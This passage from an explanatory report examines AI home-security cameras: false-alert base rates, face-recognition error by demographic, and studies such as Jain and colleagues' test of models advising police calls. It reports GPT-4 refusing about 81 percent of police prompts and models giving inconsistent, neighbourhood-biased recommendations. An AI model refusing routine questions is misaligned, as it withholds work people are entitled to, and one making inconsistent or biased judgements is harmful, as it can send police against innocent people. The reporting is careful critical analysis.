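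Evidence can also lower the probability that someone is a burglar. Someone who unlocks the door with a key and enters the alarm code is much less likely to be one, and a system that looks only for signs of threat would miss that.

### Which conclusions survive other assumptions

The location of the house makes some difference. Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Key Findings from the 2024 NCVS* gives property crime rates of 181.6 per 1,000 households in urban areas, 96.1 in suburbs and 48.3 in rural areas. If burglary follows the same pattern, precision in the empty house is about 3.4 percent in a city and 0.9 percent in the countryside. Larger changes to the example give these results:

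| Empty house | Precision | Responses that clear their threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Original assumptions | 1.9% | Warning |
| Ten times the burglary rate | 16% | Warning |
| Software misreads 1% of innocent entries, not 10% | 16% | Warning |
| Both changes | 66% | Warning |
| Both changes, and one innocent entry a year, not five | 90% | Warning, police call |

An automatic police call on a first alert is justified only if all of these assumptions are favourable, and automatic force is not justified even then. The alarm industry's record gives a similar result to the example. If 98 percent of alarms are false, a police call needs further evidence that is about 250 times as likely to appear when an alarm is real as when it is false. If 95 percent are false, the evidence needs to be about 95 times as likely.

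Warnings in an empty house remain worthwhile under most changes in conditions, as long as a needless warning does less than about a fiftieth as much harm as a useful one does good. Porch warnings are more sensitive to such changes. Doubling the number of passers-by, or moving the house to the countryside, lowers the porch camera's figure to below 0.1 percent.

The police result is most sensitive to the assumed ratio of 5. Many police departments have responded to burglar alarms for decades even though only about 2 percent were real. By the formula, responding makes sense only if a correct response does about 50 times as much good as a false one does harm. A defender of automatic police calls could argue that police should treat camera alerts the same way.

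A false alert from an AI camera is more likely to end in a confrontation than one from an ordinary burglar alarm. The alarm sends officers to a building, where they usually find nobody, while the camera sends them to a person, perhaps with a description of his clothes and a claim that he is breaking in. Police give ordinary alarms low priority, which suggests that many of them don't think catching the occasional burglar justifies answering so many false alarms.

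A defender could instead raise B, since a police call that stops a violent attack might save a life. But if the benefit comes only from stopping violent intruders, the base rate must exclude the other burglars in the example, which lowers precision.

The total number of calls matters too. Tapp and Coen's figures imply about 134 million American households. If one in ten had the porch camera from the example, and each alert went straight to the police, the cameras would make about 98 million false calls a year. RapidSOS says that public safety agencies handle over 170 million emergencies a year through its system. Its response to the growing number of alarm calls is an AI system that answers the phone and asks the questions, so a home camera's false call might pass through two machines before a person considered it.

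### Oakland's million alerts

Police in Oakland, California, use 290 Flock Safety cameras to photograph passing vehicles and compare their number plates with "hotlists" of vehicles that police are looking for. The police department's annual report, in the Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission's *Meeting Agenda* (2026), lists 638,747,333 plate reads and 1,099,837 hotlist alerts in 2025. That is one alert for about every 580 reads, but still around 3,000 alerts a day.

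Of the alerts, 657,345 came from official lists, 111,587 from lists made by Oakland's own officers, and 330,905 from other agencies' lists. More than 620,000 were for stolen plates. The department has left alerts for stolen plates and stolen vehicles off because it doesn't have the staff to respond. It says Flock is working on a way to turn them on only in quieter hours.

Officers logged 425 successes from the system that year, including 162 arrests. That is one success for about 2,600 alerts, but it isn't the system's precision, because officers never tried to act on most of the alerts and Oakland doesn't see the results that other agencies record. Without the alerts from other agencies' lists and those for stolen plates and vehicles, there was still only one logged success for about 270 alerts. But some of those alerts only told an investigator where a car was, and may have been useful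 without leading to a logged success.

Repeat sightings also make alert counts hard to interpret, because a stolen car that passes 70 cameras can produce 70 correct alerts. Carscoops' *Oakland Police Got So Many Stolen Car Flock Alerts* (2026) quotes a critic, Bryan Culbertson, who compared about 3,000 stolen cars with 70 times as many alerts and called the system "useless noise". Rahul Sidhu, Flock's chief strategy officer, commented that any department with limited resources would struggle with the volume. The two men could both be right, because even a correct alert is no use to a department that has nobody to send.

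If porch cameras called the police directly, the volume of alerts would probably lead officers to ignore whole categories of them, as happened in Oakland, and so miss real burglaries. The Oakland figures don't provide an error rate for home cameras, because nobody knows how many of the million alerts were wrong, and matching a plate to a list is a much narrower task than judging whether a visitor is dangerous.

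Oakland's rules also treat an alert as weak evidence. Officers may follow a car because of an alert, but before stopping it they must check by eye that the plate, make, model and colour match the record. The policy requires this because the cameras sometimes misread plates and the downloaded lists can be out of date. Home cameras have a much harder task than matching plates. The rare-event problem also affects the software behind the false alarm at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, since hardly anyone in a school corridor has a gun.

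### What "95% fewer false alarms" leaves out

If a company advertises that its AI produces 95 percent fewer false alarms, that figure is a reduction, while Intel's 95 percent is the share of alarms that are false. To work out what share of the AI's alarms are real, a buyer also needs to know how many false alarms there were before and how many real threats the system still catches.

If the older product was the porch camera from the example, a 95 percent cut leaves about 0.37 false alerts a year and a precision of 2.5 percent. If it was the camera at the empty house, precision would be about 28 percent. The older product might also have been a camera that reacts to any movement, including cats and branches, and sends 50 false alerts a day. The same cut would still leave more than 900 false alerts a year and a precision of about 0.001 percent. None of these results would justify an automatic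 police call under the assumptions above.

A company could truthfully claim 95 percent fewer false alarms without improving its detector. If the porch camera discarded 95 percent of its alerts at random, it would lose the same share of false alarms and real ones. Precision would stay at 0.13 percent, and the camera would miss about 19 burglars in 20.

To work out precision, a buyer needs to know how many alerts the system raised over a known period, and how many of them were real, in homes with similar foot traffic. The buyer also needs to know how many real threats the system missed.

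## How do cameras mistake who or what they see?

The assumed rate at which the software wrongly flags innocent people was one in a thousand in the porch example and one in ten in the empty-house example. How realistic those rates are depends on the type of mistake. The software can misread the scene, such as by reporting a fire where there is only a car. It can also misidentify a person, by failing to recognise a resident or by mistaking a stranger for one.

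### Brake lights, bears and reflections

Kristi Buckley was at work in Houston when her Wyze camera sent an alert that her neighbour's house was on fire. The camera had mistaken the brake lights of the neighbour's car in the dark for flames. The Wall Street Journal reported this in May 2026, in an article that Hindustan Times also ran as *Are Those Brake Lights or a House on Fire?* A Ring customer on Long Island got an alert about "a dark-colored bear" that was actually a fat raccoon. In Florida, a camera from Amazon's Blink brand reported someone at Vanessa Soderstrom's sliding glass door, but it had recorded her niece's reflection. It later described Soderstrom, who was sweeping in brown clothes, as a brown bear.

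Wyze's co-founder Dave Crosby told the newspaper that the descriptions are usually accurate and improve with customers' feedback, but the models still have billions of unique scenarios to learn. A Ring spokesman said that descriptions may occasionally be imprecise and that Ring uses customers' input to refine its model. Both replies are plausible, but neither includes an error rate. Readers can't work one out from the anecdotes either, because people tell reporters about mistakes like the bear but not about the hundreds of parcels the camera described correctly.

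Of these errors, the reflection is the most worrying for a system that responds automatically. The software correctly detected a person but got her location wrong, so a rule that sounds a siren when someone stands at the back door would fail in this case even with a perfect person detector.

Some errors also recur because the scene that causes them recurs. Buckley still gets fire alerts. Suppose her neighbour brakes in view of the camera on 300 evenings a year, and the software mistakes the brake lights for fire on one evening in 100. She would get three false alerts a year at a house that will probably never burn down. Someone who knows the street can correct for this, and Buckley watched the video before doing anything, but an automatic system would already have called the fire service.

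A description can also be accurate but leave out an important detail. When William Dickey, a Blink customer in Maine, stood on his porch in a horror-film clown mask, the alert read "A person is standing on the porch and looking around." Software that searches descriptions for signs of a threat would have found none.

### Why a sentence hides doubt

An object detector gives each label a confidence score, so a designer can treat "bear" at 0.41 differently from "bear" at 0.99. A vision-language model instead describes the image in a sentence, which comes without a score. It writes the sentence one word or part of a word at a time, and at each step it calculates a probability for every possible continuation. Suppose that after "a dark-colored" it gives "bear" 40 percent, "dog" 35 percent and "raccoon" 25 percent. If the software prints the most probable word, the householder reads "bear", just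 as she would if the probability had been 99 percent.

The error then spreads through the rest of the sentence, because each new word depends on the words before it. After "bear", the model is likely to continue with something a bear might do.

A maker could pass the model's probabilities on to the next step, but they are hard to interpret because they measure how likely the model is to write a word, not how likely the thing it describes is to be there. For example, the model could split the probability of one fire between "fire" and "flames", which would make it look less certain than it is.

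Correct details in some alerts can make a camera's mistakes more convincing. Buckley's camera has accurately reported "a man in a white shirt walking alongside a Ford-350", and someone who gets several alerts like that has good reason to believe the next one.

### Scores on home video

In *SmartHome-Bench*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked six models whether each of 1,203 clips from indoor and outdoor home cameras showed anything abnormal. The clips came from YouTube and other public sources and covered security, wildlife, pets, children and the care of elderly people. Human annotators labelled each clip as normal, abnormal or too ambiguous to agree on, and the researchers counted the ambiguous clips as abnormal. Several of the researchers worked at Wyze, which also supported the study.

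The table gives some of the results. The figures for normal clips follow from the precision and recall that Zhao and colleagues report.

| Model and method | Abnormal clips caught | Normal clips wrongly flagged | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, plain question | 26% | 6% | 57% |
| GPT-4o, plain question | 55% | 16% | 68% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, plain question | 81% | 42% | 71% |
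| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with rules and a second look | 82% | 25% | 79% |

In the last row, the model first condensed a long list of normal and abnormal events into short rules. It then described the clip, judged it, and checked its answer against the rules. This method raised accuracy by an average of 11.6 percentage points across five models, and the best result for any single model was 79 percent.

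If a porch camera wrongly flagged a quarter of the 7,300 innocent people it saw each year, as the systems did with normal clips, it would raise about 1,800 false alerts instead of the seven expected at the assumed rate of one in a thousand. This comparison is rough because the researchers chose their clips by searching for particular kinds of event, so the normal ones may be harder or easier to judge than an ordinary porch visit. They also counted as "abnormal" some things that wouldn't justify a siren, such as a cat alone outdoors. But a maker that claims an error rate near one in a thousand should have to show how its product came to do so much better.

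The study's precision figures, mostly between 70 and 90 percent, don't apply to a home, because about 54 percent of the clips were abnormal and almost nothing that happens on a real porch is.

Zhao and colleagues also found that comparing models can reveal some of the uncertainty that a single answer doesn't show. They gave each clip to three models and took the majority verdict. All three agreed on 781 clips, and 91.2 percent of those verdicts were right. The models split on the other 422, where the majority was right only 64.0 percent of the time. A camera system could limit its response to a notification when the models disagree. But agreement isn't proof, since all three models were wrong on about one in 11 of the clips they agreed on.

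Many of the models' errors occurred because they lacked information about who the people were. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a dog engaging with a person, which could be a pet playing with its owner or fending off an intruder. The two clips might look almost the same, so a sharper picture wouldn't necessarily help, but the researchers suggest that recognising familiar faces might.

The models in this study date from 2024, so its scores are a poor guide to how current models would do on the same clips. *HomeSafe-Bench* (2026) tested whether newer models could spot dangerous actions in household video early enough to give a useful warning. The top performers often warned too early. A small open-source model, InternVL3.5-8B, did better overall than OpenAI's GPT-5.1, and larger models weren't reliably better than smaller ones. The benchmark is meant for household robots, so its error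 rates don't apply to a porch camera, but its results give a reason to doubt that switching to a larger model would be enough to eliminate false alarms.

### What a face match can establish

Face recognition software scores how similar two faces are and reports a match if the score reaches a threshold. A false match happens when pictures of two different people reach the threshold, and a missed match happens when two pictures of the same person don't. The score isn't a probability, according to *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs the main public tests of this software. Each developer chooses its own scale, so a score of 0.9 in one product may mean something different in another.

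A home system compares visitors with a list of people the householder has saved and treats everyone else as a stranger. Suppose a porch camera sees 20 people a day, of whom 15 are on the list and five are not. If the software misses 10 percent of the listed people, it reports an average of 6.5 strangers a day, or about 2,400 a year. Perfect recognition would only reduce that to about 1,800, because five visitors a day, such as couriers and canvassers, would still not be on the list.

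The two errors also have different effects in shops and homes. A shop's watchlist contains suspects, so a false match casts suspicion on an innocent customer. This happened at Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain that regulators later sanctioned. A home's list contains trusted people, so a false match makes the system ignore a stranger, as could happen with SimpliSafe's service. The innocent person at risk in a home is a resident the software fails to recognize, such as a teenager who comes back late with his hood up.

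### False matches by sex, age and birthplace

Some groups get many more false matches than others. NIST reports results for one Innovatrics algorithm with its threshold set for an overall false match rate of about 1 in 33,000. The algorithm falsely matched about 1 in 16,000 pairs of different Polish men aged 20 to 35, about 1 in 200 pairs of Kenyan women aged 20 or under, and 1 in 72 pairs of Nigerian women over 65.

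Suppose a 70-year-old Nigerian-born woman is on the list at her daughter's house, and 30 other women of similar age and background visit in a year. If the home camera had the same error rates, the chance that it would mistake at least one of them for her would be 1 − (71/72)³⁰, or about 34 percent. For a young Polish man with 30 similar visitors, the chance would be about 0.2 percent.

Few burglars are women over 65, so the rates for young men matter more for security. *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026), a presentation on the same algorithm, gives false match rates for men aged 20 to 35 that range from 1 in 24,000 to about 1 in 1,550, depending on where they were born. Even at the highest rate, a burglar who was similar in age, sex and origin to four people on the list would have only about a 1 in 390 chance of being mistaken for one of them. So with clear pictures, false matches would let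 few burglars through.

NIST finds that false matches are generally more common for women, for the old and the very young, and for African and Asian faces, with exceptions. The choice of algorithm makes a large difference. In one of NIST's search tests, the false alarm rate for East Asian women was about 200 times the rate for European women, but with another algorithm no group's rate was more than three times as high. Part of the 200-fold gap arose because the database contained more than three times as many East Asian women as Eastern European women, which created more chances for a false match. NIST advises setting the threshold for whichever group has the most false matches. A camera maker could do this, but its cameras would then fail to recognise more residents.

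### From a posed portrait to a doorbell

NIST measures these false match rates on high-quality portraits of people facing the camera. Doorbell footage often shows a moving person from below, in poor light, with part of the face in shadow. Some critics say NIST's pictures are too ideal to predict errors in real use. NIST accepts that it doesn't have images with every kind of defect, but replies that the differences between groups appear even with good photographs. Poor photographs may widen or narrow those differences, depending on the algorithm. The 1 in 72 figure therefore shows that a large gap can exist, but it doesn't estimate the false match rate of any doorbell camera.

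Face recognition software is more likely to miss a match when the image is poor. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* explains that weak lighting can leave dark skin underexposed, and that a camera at the wrong height for a very tall or short person records the face at an angle. A doorbell camera has a fixed height and often works at night, so it could mistake a tall, dark-skinned resident for a stranger more often than the rest of his family.

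Distance causes both missed matches and false matches. Suppose a doorbell records 1,920 pixels across a 160-degree view, or 12 pixels per degree. A face 15 centimetres wide covers about 100 pixels at one metre, 34 at three metres and 17 at six. The software may find no match for such a small face, or it may match the wrong person. Grother shows a case in which a face image of 32 by 24 pixels got a high similarity score against a different person. He also shows that both errors become more common as the head turns away from the camera. A system could avoid many of these errors by not comparing faces below a certain size, as Google does when it filters blurry shots out of its face libraries.

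Recent algorithms handle bad angles much better than older ones. Grother put his own 2004 portrait into a database of 12 million other people and searched it with later photographs of himself. Leading algorithms from around 2023 ranked that portrait first even when he had turned his head 60 degrees. In the 2026 version of the test, they did so from a full side view. This demonstration used one man's photographs, so it gives no error rate, and the software still failed on some of them. The remaining errors mostly involve very poor images, children, injuries and many years of aging. Grother also warns about products that keep running old algorithms, which could include a camera bought five years ago.

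A field test in England shows how strict settings work outdoors. University of Cambridge researchers sent 188 actors past police cameras in Chelmsford, according to Liberty Investigates' *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*. The system identified about half of the people on its watchlist, and false matches were extremely rare. Missing half may be acceptable to police looking for suspects, but a home camera with the same results would treat residents as strangers about half the time. Its maker would probably choose a lower match threshold and accept more false matches.

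The Essex system was also more likely to correctly identify Black participants than others, and men than women. Poor exposure of dark skin would have made Black participants harder to identify. The difference may arise because a group with higher match scores gets more correct matches and more false ones at the same threshold. A maker can't tell from portrait tests alone which residents its camera will miss.

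There is much less evidence from home products. In T3's *3 smart home security lessons we can learn from Sainsbury's*, a reviewer reports some errors when she tested Familiar Faces, Ring's feature for recognising people the householder knows. She attributes such errors to lighting, camera angles and partly hidden faces but gives no figures. A useful test would record residents and strangers at real front doors, by day and night and at several distances, and report both error rates for each group. Neither the NIST tests nor the Essex trial did this, and SmartHome-Bench had no list of residents to match against.

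### The wrong customer at Sainsbury's

Even a correct match can lead to action against the wrong person. Sainsbury's, a British supermarket chain, uses a system called Facewatch that compares shoppers' faces with a list of people linked to earlier thefts or violence. On 6 August 2026, Matt Arnold was waiting at a self-service till in the East Dulwich store in London for staff to approve an alcohol purchase. Two managers told him to leave because of an incident earlier in the week, according to Asian Trader's *Sainsbury’s pauses Facewatch system in East Dulwich store after customer wrongly challenged*. He says a staff member told him the AI had identified him.

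Sainsbury's apologised and suspended the system at that store, but both companies blame human error. Facewatch says it sent a correct alert about somebody else and staff approached Arnold by mistake, according to IBTimes UK's *Sainsbury's Facing Scrutiny Over 200-Store Facial Recognition Expansion After Misidentification Chaos*. In IBTimes UK's *Sainsbury's AI Facial Recognition Flags Innocent Shopper as Shoplifter*, Arnold says he looked back from the entrance and saw his face ringed in red on a monitor. Both accounts could be true, because some monitors circle every face they detect. In January, staff at another Sainsbury's store had ordered Warren Rajah to leave, although he wasn't in the Facewatch database.

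Sainsbury's says the system is 99.98 percent accurate. This figure covers two algorithms and a human check, but not what happens after the alert reaches a shop worker's device, so neither man's removal would count as an error. It's unclear what the other 0.02 percent is a share of. Facewatch sent 297,433 alerts to British retailers in the first half of 2026, so if 0.02 percent of alerts are wrong, about 59 of those were false. If the figure means 0.02 percent of all faces scanned, a store with 20,000 customers a week would produce about four false alerts every week.

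Alerts can stay on staff devices for up to an hour, by which time the person in the picture may have left. A home camera could also respond too late, even with no staff involved. If a thief grabs a parcel and runs, and a neighbour who saw it happen walks over to look, a siren or spoken warning that starts a few seconds late will be aimed at the neighbour. This should happen less often on a porch than in a supermarket because far fewer people are there, but the system would still need to check that the person in view is the one it judged.

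## Can a model judge whether the police are needed?

A camera can pick out the right person, describe him accurately and still have no basis for deciding whether to call the police. Suppose a man tries a front door at dusk, finds it locked and steps back. He could be a burglar looking for an unlocked house, a guest whose hosts told him to let himself in, or a confused neighbour who thinks he lives there. The footage might look the same in all three cases.

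The camera can't show some of the relevant facts, such as whether the man has permission to enter. The judgment also depends on norms, the shared rules about how people should behave and how others should respond. Even a family who recognised the confused neighbour could disagree about whether to phone his daughter or ask the police to check on him.

A camera maker might use software only to detect facts and a fixed rule to turn them into a decision, such as "if a stranger tries the handle, call the police". Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, found a problem with this design. They invented four simple codes, including a school's rules on meals and a building's rules on dogs, and collected 2,000 pictures or comments for each. Some online workers said only whether certain features were present, such as a large dog. Others read the code and said whether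 the item broke it.

People were less willing to say that an item broke the rule than to report the features that made it a violation. The average gap was under 8 percentage points for the clothing and online comment codes, and 15 to 20 points for the meal and dog codes. Models trained on the labels for those features found more violations than people did under all four codes. A camera trained this way might call the police on people whom a resident, looking at the same facts, would leave alone. The codes were fictional and the answers had no consequences, so the size of the gap may be different for police calls.

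### 928 clips from Ring's social network

The other option is to ask a model directly whether to call the police. Jain, Calacci and Wilson (2024) tried this in *As an AI Language Model, "Yes I Would Recommend Calling the Police"*, using 928 clips that Ring customers posted in 2019 on Neighbors, Ring's social network. The clips came from the Los Angeles, San Francisco and New York areas, and each showed one person for less than a minute. Paid annotators saw an actual or attempted theft or break-in in about 39 percent of them. In the rest, someone waited at the door, left again or talked to the resident.

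The researchers gave GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 and Claude 3 Sonnet up to ten still frames from each clip, without sound. They asked in separate prompts whether a crime was happening and whether the police should be called, and ran each prompt three times. All three models are long out of date, so the results below don't predict what a current model would do.

| Model | Yes to police, crime shown | Yes to police, no crime shown | Likelihood ratio of a yes |
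|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, when it answered | 38.9% | 11.9% | 3.3 |
| Gemini 1.0 | 57.9% | 38.5% | 1.5 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 46.6% | 43.0% | 1.1 |

The models rarely answered that a crime was happening. Gemini never did, GPT-4 did in 10 of its 2,784 responses, and Claude did in about 12 percent. In most cases where a model recommended calling the police, it had therefore answered that no crime was happening, given an unclear answer or refused to answer.

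Jain and colleagues call this norm inconsistency, which means a model applies different norms in similar situations or makes judgements that don't fit its own account of the facts. In one clip, a visitor waited at a door. When asked about a crime, GPT-4's answer was that the person was simply standing there and checking some papers. Its answer to the question about the police described suspicious lingering and possible mail theft, and recommended a call.

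A resident who sees no crime might still reasonably call the police because she can't tell what is happening, or because the confused neighbour needs help. But the models' answers also had surprisingly little to do with what people did in the clips. Gemini recommended the police for 65 percent of clips in which someone came to the door and left, but for only 57 percent of home break-ins. Claude recommended them for 46 percent of clips of people waiting at a door and 42 percent of vehicle break-ins. GPT-4 separated these cases much better, recommending the police for 78 percent of home break-ins and 9 percent of clips of people waiting, but it answered only 23 of the 213 police prompts about home break-ins.

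The models also often disagreed with each other. GPT-4 and Gemini gave different types of answer for 30.4 percent of clips, Gemini and Claude for 65.4 percent, and GPT-4 and Claude for 76.8 percent. The two higher figures partly reflect Claude's frequent "it depends" answers, which count as disagreement with either a yes or a no. Even so, a householder's choice of model would have made a large difference to whether the police were called.

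### Night, neighbourhood and skin tone

Jain and colleagues used regression, which estimates the effect of each factor while holding the others constant. Darkness raised the chance of a yes by 33 to 48 percentage points, depending on the model. In all three models, darkness had a larger effect than the person stealing something.

One version of their regression, without the neighbourhood data, gives these estimates for a light-skinned man who waits at a door, as the neighbour with the misdelivered parcel might:

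| Model | Chance of a yes by day | Chance of a yes at night |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, when it answered | 6% | 52% |
| Gemini 1.0 | 23% | 59% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 39% | 72% |

Some increase at night is reasonable, since fewer people have an ordinary reason to visit. But the neighbour is doing the same thing in both columns, and at 11 p.m. each model was more likely than not to recommend calling the police.

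The researchers also looked up the racial make-up of the area where each clip came from, but didn't give this information to the models. With other factors held constant, GPT-4 and Gemini were less likely to recommend calling the police in areas where a larger share of residents were white. When that share was 50 percentage points higher, the estimated chance of recommending the police was about 16 points lower for GPT-4 and 8 points lower for Gemini. Claude's estimate was in the same direction but could easily have been due to chance.

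The raw rates make the effect look less certain. On clips without a crime, all three models recommended the police about equally often in majority-white and majority-minority areas. On clips with a crime, Gemini recommended them 64.7 percent of the time in majority-white areas and 51.8 percent in majority-minority areas. The neighbourhood effect therefore depends on the regression's adjustments, and for GPT-4 it comes from only 257 clips. This is enough evidence to justify testing products for the bias, but it gives a poor estimate of how large the bias would be.

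It's unclear what the models were responding to. The clips showed little beyond the front of a house, and the researchers suspect that something in the background influenced the models. Gemini also used phrases such as "casing the property" more often in majority-minority areas, while GPT-4 mentioned delivery workers more often in majority-white ones. Calacci points out in MIT News' *Study: AI could lead to inconsistent outcomes in home surveillance* that a company testing for skin-tone bias might miss a neighbourhood effect.

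The study found no clear evidence that the models were more likely to recommend the police for darker-skinned people. Gemini was about 6 percentage points less likely to do so, partly because it gave more ambiguous answers about them. The other two models showed no significant difference. The study could still have missed a moderate bias, since the 95 percent interval for Claude runs from about 3 points less likely to 10 points more likely.

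### A yes that was almost no evidence

In majority-white areas, Claude recommended calling the police for 47.9 percent of clips with a crime and 41.9 percent of clips without one, so it was about 1.1 times as likely to recommend calling when there was a crime. In majority-minority areas, the rates were 45.4 and 45.1 percent. That ratio is almost exactly 1, so a recommendation to call the police gave almost no information about whether a clip showed a crime.

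A police call from the empty house needed a ratio of about 260. If the models' ratios applied there, a yes from Claude would raise the chance of a real burglary only from 1.9 to about 2.1 percent, and a yes from GPT-4, whose ratio was 3.3, would raise it to about 6 percent.

Claude's advice not to call the police was, if anything, a better sign of a crime than its advice to call them. It advised against calling for 13.5 percent of clips with a crime and 10.0 percent of clips without one, so it was about 1.35 times as likely to do so when there was a crime. Much of this difference came from vehicle break-ins, which happen further from the door.

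Even the six-point difference in majority-white areas may be partly chance. Jain and colleagues report it as statistically significant, but they counted the three runs of each clip as separate evidence, although Claude nearly always gave the same answer in all three. In their regression, which corrects for this repetition, Claude was not significantly more likely to recommend calling the police for crimes than for other clips.

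### Weak points in the study

People usually post a clip on Neighbors because something in it worried them, so the innocent visitors in the sample probably looked more suspicious than most. The models might have recommended calling the police less often for ordinary visitors. The sample is more realistic for a product that filters out routine visits and sends the model only events that already look odd.

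The crime labels are also uncertain. Annotators worked from the same footage as the models, and their instructions gave trying to open a door or window as an example of a break-in. The guest whose hosts told him to let himself in would count as a burglar, and a model that left him alone would count as missing a crime. The study has no police records or residents' accounts to correct such cases.

GPT-4 refused to answer about 81 percent of the prompts about calling the police, and the researchers left these refusals out of their calculations. They argue that a company could avoid refusals by rewording the question or asking again. If a product treated every refusal as a decision not to call, GPT-4's rate of needless calls would fall from 11.9 to 2.6 percent, but it would request the police for only 5.9 percent of the crimes.

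Nobody showed the clips to a group of residents and asked whether they would call the police. Jain and colleagues doubt that people would call the police for around 40 percent of clips without a crime. That seems right, but they left the comparison to later work. Without it, the study shows that the models' answers were erratic but not that they were worse than people's.

The prompts were bare. They called the person "unfamiliar", which makes the visit sound suspicious, and included nothing about expected guests, the harm of a mistaken call or what should count as a reason to call. A careful maker would include all of this, which might improve the results a lot. But Calacci worried that someone would connect an off-the-shelf model to a camera and let it phone the police, and a bare prompt is a fair test of that kind of product.

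### Tests of newer models

No one appears to have published a rerun of the study on models from 2025 or 2026. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) still uses the GPT-4 answers about the visitor and his papers to illustrate norm inconsistency. *Evaluation of Vision-LLMs in Surveillance Video* (2025) asked models to name the act in a clip, but not to say what anyone should do about it. Even that task goes beyond what a camera can see, because the paper defines burglary as "Unauthorized intrusion to commit theft", which depends on permission and intent.

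The closest newer test is Wyze's *OpenHome* (Wang, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2026). It evaluated 32 models on 2,254 multiple-choice questions about 1,118 home-camera clips. Some questions were about what a person or animal was trying to do, and others were about how the householder should respond, where doing nothing could be the right answer. Each had four options, so guessing would score about 25 percent.

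| Question | Gemini 4 Argon | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-4o (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does the subject intend? | 87.2% | 84.5% | 51.3% |
| What should the householder do? | 89.5% | 86.5% | 55.0% |
| In what order did things happen? | 65.7% | 56.8% | 38.1% |
| How many people or objects are there? | 66.1% | 61.6% | 33.1% |

This is a large improvement in two years, so the 2024 error rates are a poor estimate for current models. But it doesn't show that current models can decide whether to call the police. The right response was always one of the four options, whereas a camera system has to come up with it unaided. Models including GPT-6 Astra and two older Gemini models also helped write the questions. This may have favoured models from those families, although nine people checked the facts against the video.

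Wang and colleagues also required that every question be answerable from the footage alone, and they ruled out answers that depended on who the person was. That is sensible for a test of video understanding, but it excludes cases like the man at the door handle, where the answer depends on who he is.

The scores also don't separate harmless mistakes from needless police calls. Gemini 4 Argon got 18 of the 171 questions about the householder's response wrong. If one in ten of those errors was a needless police call, and the same rate held for the 7,300 innocent people a year on the example porch, the camera would make nearly 80 such calls a year. The true figure could be far lower because the questions were deliberately difficult, but the benchmark doesn't measure it.

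Another recent test suggests that bias remains where the facts are unclear. In *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, to read transcripts of emergency calls and rate on a five-level scale how urgently police should respond. The transcripts came in pairs that differed only in a detail such as the suspect's race, a person's gender or Islamic dress.

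In six scenarios with violence in progress, these details shifted the rating by an average of 0.015 levels. In the other nine, which included loitering and an abandoned bag, the average shift was 0.207. A five-level scale may miss small changes in judgement, but the difference between the two groups is large. It appeared even though the prompt instructed the models to consider only the incident and any danger.

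The shifts didn't follow a single stereotype. When the caller reported a man following them home, describing him as Black lowered the average urgency rating in English by 0.22 levels and GPT-5.2's rating by 0.5. The same description slightly raised the urgency for a drunk man outside a bar. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated a man loitering near a monument 1.67 levels less urgent in English when the report referred to his Muslim identity, but most models rated an abandoned bag more urgent after a similar reference.

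The models read written calls and chose a priority for the police response, not whether to contact the police. Still, most ambiguous visits to a home are more like the loitering cases than the stabbings. If a camera system writes a description and has a model judge it, the description could introduce the same kind of cue by mentioning the visitor's skin colour or headscarf.

### What better vision would and would not fix

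Some of the 2024 failures were probably perceptual errors. A better model is more likely to detect a hand lifting a parcel or to recognise a courier's scanner in poor light. It could also track the order of events more reliably. This matters because a visitor who rings the bell, waits and then tries the handle looks more like a guest than one who tries the handle first. Even the best model in the Wyze test got about a third of the questions about order wrong.

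Newer systems also report events that didn't happen. *From Weapons to Events* (Mustafa and Husain, 2026) tested four systems on 27 recordings from British police body cameras. The footage didn't support 13.6 percent of the events reported by the best overall system, which also attributed 27.7 percent of the speech to the wrong speaker. On a doorstep, a system that confused speakers could attribute a householder's threat to the visitor. Body cameras move constantly and many of the recordings showed severe incidents, so a fixed porch camera may well do better.

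If a model has learned to associate certain houses or streets with crime, the neighbourhood effect would remain even with perfect vision. A sharper picture could even give the model more cues for that association. Perfect vision also wouldn't settle how much suspicion justifies a police call, because communities differ on this. Jain and colleagues accept that models may reasonably differ on it too, but a householder can't tell which community's norms a model has learned. A maker could at least write down the rule, such as allowing a call only when someone forces a door or window, and then test whether the model follows it.

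The man at the door handle would be hard to judge even under a well-written rule, because the video doesn't show whether his hosts are expecting him. A message from them telling the system that a friend would let himself in at seven would help more than a better camera.

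## What happens when a false alert sends the police?

If officers came for the man at the door handle, an explanation from him or his hosts would probably end the visit. But it could go much worse, because officers who expect a burglar or a gunman prepare for one before they know who is there. A false alert at a Maryland high school in 2025 ended with police pointing guns at teenagers, and official records show how that happened almost to the minute.

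### Nineteen minutes at Kenwood High School

On the evening of 20 October 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen finished football practice at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County and waited outside with three friends for a ride home. He ate a bag of Doritos and put the empty bag in his pocket, according to The Banner, a Baltimore news outlet.

The school's cameras run Omnilert, the gun-detection software that raised no alarm at Antioch before the shooting. Omnilert's staff review any detection above a set threshold before passing it to the school (Matthews, 2026, *What is Omnilalert?*). The software flagged something in Allen's hand with a confidence score of 90 percent, according to the students' later lawsuit, as reported in IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun*. An Omnilert reviewer thought the picture closely resembled a gun and forwarded it within seconds.

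The alert went out at 7:04 p.m., according to the timeline in Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025). By 7:06, the district's executive director of school safety, a school safety manager and a police officer who works with the schools had reviewed and cancelled it. Under the district's procedure, the alert should not have gone any further, because the safety department contacts the police only about alerts it has validated.

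At 7:17 the principal reported the alert to the school's resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school. Classes had finished for the day, so the resource officer called the local precinct. The lawsuit alleges that the principal sent him a screenshot of Allen, that the resource officer forwarded it to the police, and that a dispatcher sent officers at 7:21. The first officer arrived at 7:23, responding to a report of "a suspicious person with a weapon".

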